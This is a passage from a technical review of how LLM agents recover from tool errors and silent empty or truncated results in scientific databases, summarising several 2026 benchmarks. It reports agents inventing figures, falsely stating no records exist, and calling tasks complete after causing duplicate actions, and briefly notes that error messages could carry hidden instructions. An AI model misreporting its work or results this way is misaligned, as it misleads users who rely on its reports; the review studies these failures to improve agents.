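Later steps also depend on earlier ones. In BixBench3, the share of results that passed was 0.30 one step from the raw data, 0.44 two steps away and 0.24 further on. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over long chains of analysis. That may explain the low final figure, but accumulation alone would not produce the rise at the second step, so the types of result probably differ in difficulty too. In OmicsBench, scores fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first and second subtasks for every combination, and subtasks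 that built on earlier answers scored lower than those that did not. These figures measure correct results, not failed calls, so they can't give a value for *p*.

A developer therefore can't reliably use an average failure rate per call to estimate how often runs will finish. It is better to count unfinished runs directly and record the cause of each.

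## How agents respond to error messages

When the harness passes an error to the model, the right next step depends on the error's cause, which is often only partly clear from the message.

### Four kinds of error

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors into four kinds. The scientific examples here are invented:

| Kind | Example | Correct response |
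|---|---|---|
| Transient | A materials database returns "503 Service Unavailable" | Repeat the same call, perhaps after a short wait |
| Fixable | A property lookup returns "Unknown property 'bandgap'. Use 'band_gap'." | Call again with the corrected value |
| Unrecoverable | A crystal-structure database returns "403 Forbidden: subscription required" | Stop calling the tool and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A simulation stops with "exit code 1" and no explanation | Depends on the context, e.g. read the log, change the settings or report the failure |

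A timeout can be more than one kind of error. If a database lookup times out because of a network fault, the same call will probably work a moment later. If a quantum-chemistry calculation exceeds its time limit, it will most likely time out again, so the agent needs a faster method or a longer limit. Woo and colleagues' software classifies network timeouts as transient and timeouts of commands the agent ran itself as ambiguous.

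After an unrecoverable error, the agent should give up on the tool but not necessarily on the question. An agent locked out of one database may be able to find the band gap of cuprous oxide in another, or predict it. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test agents in three situations: the original tool works on a retry, only a substitute tool works, or nothing works. They point out that if faults come and go at random, an agent that retries everything can look robust by luck.

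### Recovery with scientific tools

Shen and colleagues' SciAgentGym has 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, many of them built on standard software packages. Shen and colleagues tested models on 259 tasks, about four-fifths of which take at least four steps in the expert solution. When a call fails, the agent receives a detailed error message. From 6,617 errors, the researchers calculated four rates:

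| Measure | Definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | How often the action after a failed call differs from that call | 32.9% |
| Tuning | How often a second call to the same tool with different arguments succeeds | 6.6% |
| Switching | How often a move to another tool or approach succeeds | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | How often the agent avoids repeating the failed call exactly and failing again | 35.7% |

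The adaptation rate is the median across models, and the others appear to be too.

Adaptation counts an exact repeat as a failure to adapt, although repeating the call is the right response to a transient error. This hardly matters here because few repeats worked. The rates imply that agents repeated the call exactly after about 67% of errors, and that the repeated call also failed after about 64% of errors. Only about one repeat in 25 therefore worked, though this estimate is rough because it comes from subtracting one summary figure from another. Software that runs locally has few temporary faults, so most of these errors probably came from the calls themselves, and repeating them would not help.

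The tuning rate is more worrying because even when a model changed its arguments in response to an error, the new call failed more than nine times out of ten. Models therefore have to work out what was wrong as well as react to the error.

Shen and colleagues also compared the number of calls with success. GPT-5 solved 41.3% of tasks with an average of 3.41 calls, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, solved 23.4% with an average of 16.55. They found that weaker models often called similar tools repeatedly without getting new information. But the overall correlation between calls and success was only −0.18, so a high number of calls alone doesn't reliably indicate failure. GPT-5 probably also worked out some steps without tools, which the benchmark allows.

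The rate at which agents recovered from errors changed over the course of a run. Claude Sonnet 4 followed an error with a correct action 40% of the time at steps 2–3, 57% at steps 6–7, 9% at steps 8–9 and 63% at steps 10–12. Shen and colleagues interpret the dip as a difficult phase in the middle of a task, but it could also be due to chance if there were few errors at those steps. Qwen3-VL-8B's recovery rate fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low.

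The models in this study date from 2025, so the rates are probably too pessimistic for the best current agents. But loops still occurred in the low-scoring runs of Koch and colleagues' 2026 biology tests.

### How fault-injection benchmarks work

In SciAgentGym, the errors come mostly from the agents' own calls, so a weaker model may face more errors, and harder ones, than a stronger model. A fault-injection benchmark avoids this problem by using a program that intercepts a chosen tool call and returns an error instead of the real result.

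ToolMaze, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce in *When Tools Fail*, has 270 simulated tools for everyday work such as travel booking and finance. For each of 400 tasks, its developers first listed every valid sequence of calls, then chose which tool would fail and what error it would return. Every model gets the same error text for the same task. A transient fault affects only the first call, while a permanent one stays:

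```
transient:  first call   → 503 Service Temporarily Unavailable
            second call  → normal result

permanent:  first call   → 410 Data Source Retired
            second call  → 410 Data Source Retired
```

If several tools can do the same job, the benchmark applies the fault to whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The benchmark counts a recovery if the agent retries successfully after a transient fault, finds another valid route, or stops when there is none. Some faults return wrong data without an error message.

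Zhu and colleagues tested each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and described how to handle them. These are the shares of tasks completed by three of the nine models:

| Model | No fault | Transient error | Transient, with warning | Permanent error | Permanent, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 27.0% | 39.5% |
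| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 46.8% |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well under transient errors as with working tools. It could evidently recover from these errors but often didn't without the warning. Adding a warning to the prompt is therefore an easy first step for anyone building an agent.

Permanent errors are harder because the agent has to find another route or recognise that there isn't one. Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from an average of 38.1% of permanent errors, compared with 81.4% of transient ones. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points more recovery across all faults, including the silent ones.

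In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a trading platform, and injected one fault per run. Three of the four fault types produce an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth changes the returned data without an error message. The agent treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message.

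To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment with that from a run of the same model without a fault. But models don't do exactly the same thing twice, and two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Any effect of a fault has to be measured against that figure:

| Condition | Final state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | about 0 |
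| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.47 |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Timeouts may have ruined almost no runs, but without the comparison between fault-free runs, they would seem to have ruined 40%.

Loud/Quiet also reports less severe retry loops than SciAgentGym. After an error message, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 21.4% of runs, depending on the fault, but they kept the arguments identical in fewer than 2%. The difference probably comes more from the kind of error than from better models, since Kraishan's models are mostly of the same generation as Shen and colleagues'. An injected timeout happens once and the next call works, whereas a model that misunderstands a tool can keep getting errors. SciAgentGym is the better guide to loops in scientific agents.

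### Changing how the error reaches the model

Woo and colleagues tested whether the model responds differently when the same error arrives in another form than the usual tool result. They ran 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and varied four things:

- placement: the error stays in the tool result, or a note in a user message restates it;
- guidance: the message contains no advice, or one sentence on what to do, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed";
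- retained history: the failed call stays in the context, or the software removes it;
- turn structure: the note joins an existing message, or opens a new user turn.

The first experiment used simple lookup tools, for example for flights and parcels. With the error left in the tool result and no guidance, the six models chose the correct next action this often:

| Model | Transient: repeated the call | Fixable: corrected the call | Unrecoverable: stopped |
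|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B stopped after nearly every error, while Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again after nearly every error. Neither could reliably tell the kinds of error apart, although both have perfect or near-perfect scores in part of the table. Two models with 32 billion parameters also did poorly on transient errors, scoring 32% and 42%.

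An agent that stops after the first error may report that no information is available when the call has failed. If the database is briefly overloaded, for example, the researcher gets no answer, although a second attempt would probably have found one.

Adding guidance helped, but its position mattered. When Woo and colleagues put the guidance sentence in the tool result, Qwen3-8B repeated the call after 8% of transient errors. When they removed the failed call and put the same sentence in a note in the user's message, it repeated the call after all of them. The sentence states the correct action, so these figures measure how well a model follows advice rather than its ability to diagnose an error.

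Removing the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop when an error was unrecoverable. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when given the original tool result, but after only 2% when the software removed the failed call and added the note to the earlier message. It stopped after 100% when the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new user turn. With results pooled across all models, keeping the call and adding the new turn worked at least as well as removing the call, though Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with it.

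Woo and colleagues then built this form into an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine has to detect errors from their wording and infer their kind. On ToolMaze, it raised the pass rate on errors that came with a message by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from transient errors, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On permanent errors, agents passed by stopping rather than by completing the task, because this test used only ToolMaze tasks without alternative routes.

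The engine attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's error messages, the wrong guidance to 3.9%, and none to the rest. In a comparison run, a program that had access to the exact type of each injected fault added the guidance instead, and the pass rate rose by another 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones. Developers of scientific tools could provide some of this information themselves, because a wrapper has more information about its database than an engine that reads only the error text. For example, the wrapper could label a rate limit as temporary and an expired licence as permanent.

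On Loud/Quiet, the engine made no measurable difference. The score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Woo and colleagues suggest that one corrected step may not change the final state of a long task. The engine also gave no guidance for missing tools, which it classed as ambiguous. In Kraishan's results, timeouts and renamed parameters did little damage in that benchmark to begin with, which may also explain why handling them better made little difference.

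A small test with a coding agent is closer to research work. Each of six tasks required the agent to fetch data from a service and write a result file, and in one condition the service always refused access. Without the engine's notes, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B, and it reported the access problem in 67% and 50% of runs, respectively. With the notes, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The notes helped less consistently when faults were temporary. With them, Qwen3-32B passed every task instead of half, but Qwen3-8B passed 33% instead of 50%, a difference of one task.

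This method puts text from a tool in a user message, which models tend to treat as more authoritative than tool output. If someone hid instructions in an error message, the model might be more likely to follow them.

### Training models to recover

Another option is to train the model on errors. Shen and colleagues generated training data by executing chains of scientific tools. When a call failed, they corrected its inputs, ran it again, and kept both the failed and the successful call. Training on this data raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 23.4% to 30.1%, compared with 26.6% when training only on error-free runs.

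The score was 3.5 points higher with the error-recovery runs than without them, a difference of about nine tasks out of 259, which could be chance. Shen and colleagues therefore go too far in calling these runs essential. Chemistry improved the most, from 26.4% without the recovery runs to 35.2% with them. Materials science fell from 14.7% to 9.1%, but that is a difference of about two tasks out of 37. The subject of the training data also seems to matter, since training on web search, calendars and other general tools lowered the score to 18.5%.

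Other work reports larger effects outside science. PALADIN (2025), as Kraishan describes it, trained agents on runs with injected errors and raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%. Chen and colleagues compared training with giving the model information about recovery while it works. Their information sheet lists which tools can replace each other, how often agents recovered from each error in the past, and rules for when to retry or stop. They tested both methods on 402 customer-service tasks with a model of 4 billion parameters:

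| Method | Tasks completed with tool failures |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| Recovery training | 26.4% |
| Information sheet | 36.9% |
| Both | 40.8% |

The information sheet added 16.8 points, compared with 6.3 for training. After each task, the system updated the sheet's recovery figures based on whether the benchmark had marked the agent's work as successful. A real agent may lack this advantage, because researchers may not know for months whether an answer was right. The list of replacement tools doesn't need such feedback, and a developer could write one for a set of materials databases in an afternoon.

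Even with both methods, the model was well short of the 64.3% that the original reached with working tools. The test was severe, though, since each call had a 40% chance of failing until a run had five such failures. Chen and colleagues also tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and performance fell when calls could fail in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points.

Training can also teach a model to repeat itself. Chen and colleagues gave no reward to runs with four or more identical calls, but they still needed a constraint that kept the model close to its original behaviour. Without it, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, as more than 80% of the output became repetitive.

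### When to retry automatically

Automatic retries by the wrapper or harness suit transient errors well, because retrying is always the correct response and the model may not do so. If each retry independently has a 70% chance of succeeding, one retry recovers 70% of these errors, two recover 91% and three recover 97%. Further retries add little, and retries don't help during a long outage.

Retries are riskier when a call does more than look something up, such as submitting a job to a computing cluster, ordering a compound or starting a laboratory instrument. If the reply to a submitted job is lost, the agent receives a timeout even though the job is already running. An automatic retry then starts the job a second time.

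Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured this problem in nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, using simulated services for payments, email, software deployment and similar tasks. In an experiment with four of the models, Li wrapped the tools in software that retried timeouts, server errors and rate limits up to three times. This reduced the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

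The stronger models did better when they made the decision themselves. If an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, they usually checked before retrying, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. But checking doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. The agent looks at the list of jobs, finds nothing and submits the job again, and then the first request arrives. The same models duplicated the action 56% of the time in this situation.

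Li proves that checking cannot reliably distinguish a lost request from a delayed one without a known limit on how long a request may take. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent sees what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually resubmits lost requests must therefore also resubmit some delayed ones. Waiting works if the delay is short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before resubmitting still led to duplicates in 16% of cases.

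A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. When every action in the test accepted such a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left out the key at first or changed it for the retry. It would be safer for the wrapper to create the key and reuse it. Users can't rely on agents to report duplicates, since agents described the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had caused one.

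Most scientific tools are lookups, and repeating a lookup does no such damage, but it can still waste tool calls. Some of the chemistry tasks in Liu and colleagues' test allowed only ten calls, so three pointless retries by the model would use up almost a third of them. Retries by the wrapper don't count as steps for the model, but they take time and count toward the database's request limit. Retrying immediately after a rate-limit error can make the problem worse, so wrappers often double the wait after each attempt.

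Retries are most wasteful when the call can never succeed. If a request fails because of an unknown property name or an expired licence, the wrapper should pass the error to the model at once instead of retrying. The harness can also stop loops by comparing each new call with the last failed one. If the model makes the same call a third time, the harness can refuse to run it and return a message that the call has already failed twice with the same arguments. This could save hours of computing when the call runs a slow simulation.

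## Calls that succeed but return empty or partial results

An agent that receives an error message can tell that something went wrong. But many calls succeed and return nothing, or only some of the matching records, with no message to explain why.

### What an empty result can mean

Suppose an agent searches a materials database for measured band gaps of cuprous oxide and doesn't get the measurement it needs. There are five possible reasons:

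| Reason | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No such record exists | Nobody has published the measurement | Searches of sources with nearly complete coverage |
| The source doesn't cover it | The database holds only calculated values | The source's documentation |
| The query used the wrong words | The database lists the compound as "copper(I) oxide" | A search by formula or synonym |
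| The lookup failed | The wrapper caught a timeout and returned an empty list | The wrapper's log, or a repeat of the call |
| The list stopped early | 300 records match, but the search returned 20 | The total number of matches |

The first four can all reach the agent as the same empty list. A list that is cut short looks even less suspicious because it contains real records.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial search service for people and their jobs. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results, but the same search with "vice_president" returned none. Both calls succeeded, and the service's published description did not rule out the second term. An agent that used "vice_president" could easily conclude that companies of that size have no vice presidents.

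An empty result supports "there is none" only if the search would have found the record had it existed. Let *e* be the probability, before the search, that the record exists. Let *c* be the probability that the source holds an existing record, and *q* the probability that the query finds a record the source holds. After an empty result, the probability that the record exists anyway is

*e*(1 − *cq*) / (1 − *ecq*)

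If *e* is 50%, an empty result lowers the probability that the record exists to about 1% when the source holds 99% of existing records and the query never misses. If the source holds only 60% and the query still never misses, the probability is 29%. With 99% coverage and a query that misses 30% of the records in the source, it is 23%. If the lookup failed, *cq* is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

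An agent can't interpret an empty result without knowing something about what the source covers. A search of ClinicalTrials.gov can show whether a trial is registered there, but not whether anyone has ever run such a trial. The same limit applied to the empty band-gap field for cuprous oxide. The distinction matters most when a researcher is looking for untested compounds, because an empty result then makes a compound a candidate.

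*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends deciding for each source whether an empty result may count as a negative finding. This requires checking the actual data, including how the source records a true zero, an empty field, a missing row and a failed read.

Agents often skip this reasoning. Li and colleagues gave 12 models ordinary requests for data from such services. In 94 runs, the last search returned no rows because the model had used a term the service didn't recognise. The models tried another term in only 11 of these runs, and none of the new terms worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed, usually without qualification, and in 12% it invented a figure. The services were commercial, but scientific databases that use fixed vocabularies have the same weakness. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform gave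 access to the services.

### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues' September 2026 audit of ToolUniverse is the most detailed study of this problem with scientific tools. From a random sample of 63 resources in the library, mostly biological databases, they selected 15, which together have 104 tools.

For each resource, a coding agent compared the documentation, website, release notes and bug reports with the API and the wrappers. When it found a conflict, such as a field on the website that the API didn't return, it wrote a test question. A second agent, running on the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, had to answer the question with the tool. The questions contained real identifiers but didn't mention the suspected fault, so the second agent had no special reason to look for it.

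If the suspected failure appeared in the first run, the researchers ran four more questions aimed at the same fault, with different inputs where possible. If it didn't, they ran two more. The coding agent judged the results. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases by hand, repeating the calls, and confirmed 91 failures.

Singh and colleagues distinguish seven places where a failure can start:

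| Where the failure starts | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The resource itself | A search in ChIP-Atlas can't separate a protein from its chemically modified form |
| The API lacks a function | KEGG offers its pathway-mapping tools only on its website |
| The API has part of a function | BiGG Models returns no organism for a model, although its website displays one |
| The wrapper lacks a function | No AMPSphere tool returns the database's overall totals, although the API does |
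| The wrapper has part of a function | The BV-BRC wrapper drops measures of genome quality |
| The agent can't use the output | None confirmed |
| The agent misreads the output | The agent took a logarithmic significance score for a general confidence score |

The API accounted for 52 of the failures and the wrapper for 25. Limits of the resource and misreadings by the agent together accounted for 11, and the researchers couldn't assign a cause to the other three. In most cases, then, a better model would have received the same incomplete data. It might have noticed more often that data was missing, but it could not have recovered it from that result.

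Singh and colleagues found that missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. They also observed that the agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable API, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete.

#### One word too many

In one test, the agent had to find trials with "FDAAA 801 violations" on ClinicalTrials.gov. FDAAA 801 is the section of a US law that requires many trials to report their results. The agent searched for the whole phrase and got no results. Searching for "FDAAA 801" alone works.

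The call was valid, the service was running and the database covers the subject. The search returned nothing only because the query had one extra word, which a person might also have typed. If the agent accepts the empty list as the answer, it will report that no trials have broken the rule, which a reader could mistake for good news about compliance. Searching again with fewer words would have avoided this and taken only one more call.

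Singh and colleagues classify this case as a misreading of the output. That label fits poorly because the agent's first mistake was in writing the query, which none of the seven places covers.

In another case from the same database, the agent wasn't at fault. When a trial has no posted results, the website shows "No Results Posted", but the ToolUniverse call returns only a success status and an empty list of outcomes. The agent doesn't receive the database's definite negative answer, only an empty list that could also mean the lookup failed.

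#### A limit of 1,000 rows

The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 entries on the structures of proteins and other biological objects. The audit found that a search returns at most 1,000 entries, so a search that matches more gives an incomplete list.

Any statistic the agent calculates from the 1,000 rows may also be wrong, and it's hard to tell by how much. If the search lists the newest entries first, for example, the average resolution will probably look better than it is across the archive. An agent has to know about the limit to work around it. It can then split the search into narrower ones, say by year, and check that each returns fewer than 1,000 rows.

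This case also shows that the split between API and wrapper is only approximate. Singh and colleagues assign the limit to the wrapper but describe it as one that the API enforces. They assign the missing "No Results Posted" statement to the API but describe it as a fault in the wrapper.

#### What the numbers can't show

Of the 198 test cases, 91 (46%) were confirmed failures. Each case was included because the coding agent had already found a reason to suspect a failure, so the 46% doesn't measure how often scientific tools fail silently in general. Singh and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. They also give inconsistent accounts of how the 15 resources were selected, saying in one place that they were chosen for their documented candidate failures and in another that they were chosen randomly.

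The tests may have produced no unusable output because they were short and involved one resource at a time. Some responses nearly filled the agent's context, so they could well have overflowed it in a longer run with several tools.

Singh and colleagues propose judging tools by their "contextual reliability", the extent to which an interaction between agent and tool preserves and communicates the information, qualifiers, origin, scope and meaning that the scientific conclusion needs. By this standard, the EMDB search is reliable for finding one example of a structure but not for counting all examples, even though the call succeeds both times. The idea is useful because it ties reliability to the researcher's question, but Singh and colleagues leave turning it into a score for future work.

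### Filters that research APIs ignore

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent similar faulty requests to 15 public research APIs, including ChEMBL, UniProt and ClinicalTrials.gov. Ten of them ignored at least one filter with a plausible but wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered search. ChEMBL, for example, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Three ignored a valid filter if its value contained a typo. Of the 14 APIs they could test with requests above the page limit, six returned fewer records than requested, again without an error. In total, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways.

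The requests were deliberately faulty, so these results measure how the APIs respond to mistakes, not how often agents make them. But an agent that makes such a mistake will probably not notice it. Dip and colleagues gave seven open models documentation for nine of the APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. The models reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time, whereas they succeeded 92.1% of the time with correct documentation. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported a wrong count 57.8% of the time.

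The harness can detect an ignored filter with a few extra queries. One check changes the filter's value and repeats the search. If searches for human genes and mouse genes return the same count, the API has probably ignored the species filter. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names.

The other check uses arithmetic. For any two conditions A and B, the records that meet both, plus those that meet A but not B, must add up to all the records that meet A:

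*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose a database reports 300 tumour samples in total, but also reports that 300 passed quality control and 80 didn't. The last two counts add up to 380, so at least one of the three must be wrong. Checking the sum against the total can be unreliable if some records have no entry for quality control, because those samples may not be counted in either group.

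Neither check helps much with the search for "vice_president". The service applied that filter but didn't recognise the word, so it found no matches. Changing the value to "vp" changes the count, which is what a working filter should do. The arithmetic may also hold, because zero matches plus all the non-matches equals the total. Li and colleagues suggest repeating an empty search without the filter. If that search returns thousands of records, the source holds relevant data, but the filtered count could still be a true zero.

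A better remedy is to keep the agent from sending a term the service doesn't accept. In Li and colleagues' tests, one service accepted 18 department names, but the parameter's description gave only one as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models used a name the service didn't accept. After the researchers listed the accepted names as the parameter's allowed values, the models made no such error in 89 attempts. Many scientific vocabularies are far too long to list in a tool's description, so the agent needs a separate tool to look up the accepted term.

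### Misleading wording in tool output

A tool may have all the relevant information but return text that leaves some of it out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied this in a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool fetched 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched.

Jeffries tested four kinds of faulty wording, with ten cases of each. In every case, the underlying result stayed the same, and only its description changed. The original wording left out an important fact, and the repaired wording stated it. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered a question from each text five times, for 1,200 runs in total. Eight of the 40 cases served to tune the grading, so the main results come from the other 32. They show how often an answer contained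 a claim that was false or that the evidence couldn't support:

| Fact missing from the original wording | Original wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only part of the document | 100% | 8% |
| More records matched than the tool listed | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The first row shows a false "not found". A tool that looked for a word within a document read only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field. If it found nothing, it printed "Searched the FULL text". In one transcript of 1,031,201 characters, the word first appeared at position 1,000,072, just past the limit.

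The figure in the second row is lower because an answer counted as wrong only if it presented 20 as the total for the archive. Even with the faulty wording, an agent could pass by saying "the search returned 20 documents", which is true.

Clearer wording hardly helped with identifiers. The user asked for the number of a scanned page, but the tool's output contained only a document number. The repaired text marked this number with the prefix "doc:", but most agents still presented it as a scan number. Only 7 of 120 answers stated that the output contained no scan number. The mistake is hard to catch later because all but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. A similar mistake would be to look up TP53 in one gene register using its number from another. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference, for example by rejecting a document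 number wherever a tool expects a scan number.

#### Facts and instructions

The size of the improvement should be interpreted with some caution because the repaired wording contained instructions as well as facts. In the long-transcript example, it disclosed the search limit but also included an instruction not to tell the user that the word was absent. The original wording also contained an instruction, which allowed the agent to report the word as absent from the transcript, so agents that made this false claim were doing what the tool's output permitted.

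The experiment therefore compares a misleading text that encourages the error with a complete text that includes both the relevant fact and an instruction not to make the error. The results can't show how well agents would do with only the fact, such as "searched 1,000,000 of 1,261,167 characters". This matters little for repairing a tool, because a developer can add both the fact and the instruction.

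The test also gave each agent a single tool result and did not let it make another call, whereas an agent in normal use could search again. Jeffries chose the cases because the archive's tools had these faults, so the rates do not measure how common the faults are.

#### Why a second model didn't help

Some systems use a second model, a verifier, to check whether the tool output supports the agent's answer. For the first three kinds of fault, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers and had three models judge each one against the output in its original wording and in its repaired wording. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments with the original wording and rejected them in all 90 with the repaired wording.

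The verifiers were doing what they had been asked to do. "The archive contains exactly 20 documents" does seem to follow from "Found 20 document(s)", and they had no other information. In a further test with 46 false answers that agents had actually written, Jeffries varied both the question and the evidence:

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with the tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
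|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The models could recognise the errors once they were given the facts and asked the right question. So a verifier that reads only the same text as the agent offers almost no protection here. It needs its own access to the source, or at least to a record of what the tool did.

It may be easier to look for the fault in the code. Jeffries used a short prompt to have coding agents compare each tool's output text with what the program does. The agents found both faults still in the archive's system and twelve others. With the same prompt, they found one misleading output in each of two popular open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes.

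### Is a total count enough?

The simplest repair for a list that stops early is to state the total. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested how much this helps with tasks such as cancelling a flight reservation under a given name. Two reservations matched the name, so the agent should have checked which one the user meant. These are the shares of runs in which the agent acted without asking:

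| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | 3 newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Earlier models often ignored the count of records and responded much better when they saw both records. The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) opened the second record whenever the count showed there was one. But when the tool results gave no sign of a second record, they acted almost every time, as they did when only one existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because no agent can behave differently in two situations that produce the same tool results before it asks a question.

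A search for a compound can go wrong in the same way as cancelling a reservation. If a database has two crystal structures for one formula and the wrapper returns only the first, even an excellent model will use that structure unless something reveals the other. Adding the total number of matches to the result is therefore well worth the small effort, especially now that the best models act on it.

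### Labelling each result

Song proposes a more general remedy, in which software attaches one of four labels to every piece of evidence that the agent needs:

- **resolved**: the lookup returned a value;
- **empty match**: the lookup worked and found nothing;
- **lookup error**: the lookup failed;
- **stale**: the information is too old to rely on.

If anything the answer requires has a label other than "resolved", the agent should withhold its conclusion or pass the question to a person, and name what is missing. It should never turn an empty match or an error into a default such as zero or "no". (The choice between declining and giving a partial answer is a separate problem.)

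Song describes a method for designing agents and doesn't test the labels in a controlled experiment. They also don't cover all five reasons for a missing record. An unrecognised word and a gap in the source's coverage would both produce "empty match", while a list that stops early could pass as "resolved". A wrapper can fill these gaps by adding a few facts to the label. Here is an invented result for cuprous oxide:

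```json
{"status": "empty_match",
 "source": "materials database, calculated values only",
 "query_run": {"formula": "Cu2O", "property": "band_gap"},
 "ignored_filters": [],
 "total_matches": 0,
 "returned": 0,
 "data_as_of": "2026-11-30"}
```

The agent can tell from the source description that measurements may exist elsewhere. It can check the query to see what the wrapper searched for, and the two counts would differ if the list had stopped early. There is no standard format for missing records, so each developer has to choose one for now.

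There is good evidence that agents report a failure honestly if the tool result is marked as a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on simulated tool results that never contained a usable value. When the status was "error", the model never made up an answer or gave a false reason for not having one. When the status was "ok", it did one or the other in 8.1% of cases with an empty result, 18.6% with outdated information and 45.3% with a blacked-out value.

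Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The model writes this label, not the tool, so a developer can add it without changing any wrapper. But every result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. The test can't show how often the label would make a model reject a good result. The label also wouldn't help with "Found 20 document(s)", which gives no sign of a failure.

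### Where labels fall short

A literature search is difficult to label because it rarely comes back empty. Most search engines return the passages closest to the query, even if they are irrelevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the passages that answered 557 questions from a Wikipedia index and had the search tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. The message was always accurate because those passages were no longer in the index.

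Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 84% of the questions, compared with 24% when they received irrelevant passages. A plain empty list worked almost as well, at 79%. Placing a warning above the irrelevant passages raised the rate only to 29%, so it's better to leave out poor results than to include them with a warning. The message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which mostly answered from memory.

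A real search tool would have to detect when it had found nothing useful. The researchers tried a simple detector based on the search engine's scores, set to reject at most 5% of answerable searches. It detected a miss for only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that assessed each passage detected more, 61% and 71%, but it also wrongly reported a miss for about a third of the answerable questions. For literature searches, then, an "empty match" label would often be missing or wrong.

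Even an accurate warning may not change the answer. Dip and colleagues tested this with counting questions on a simulated database that silently returned wrong totals. The harness ran the arithmetic check described above and then either warned the model or withheld the count:

| Wrong answers | No check | Warning | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 1.7% |
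| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
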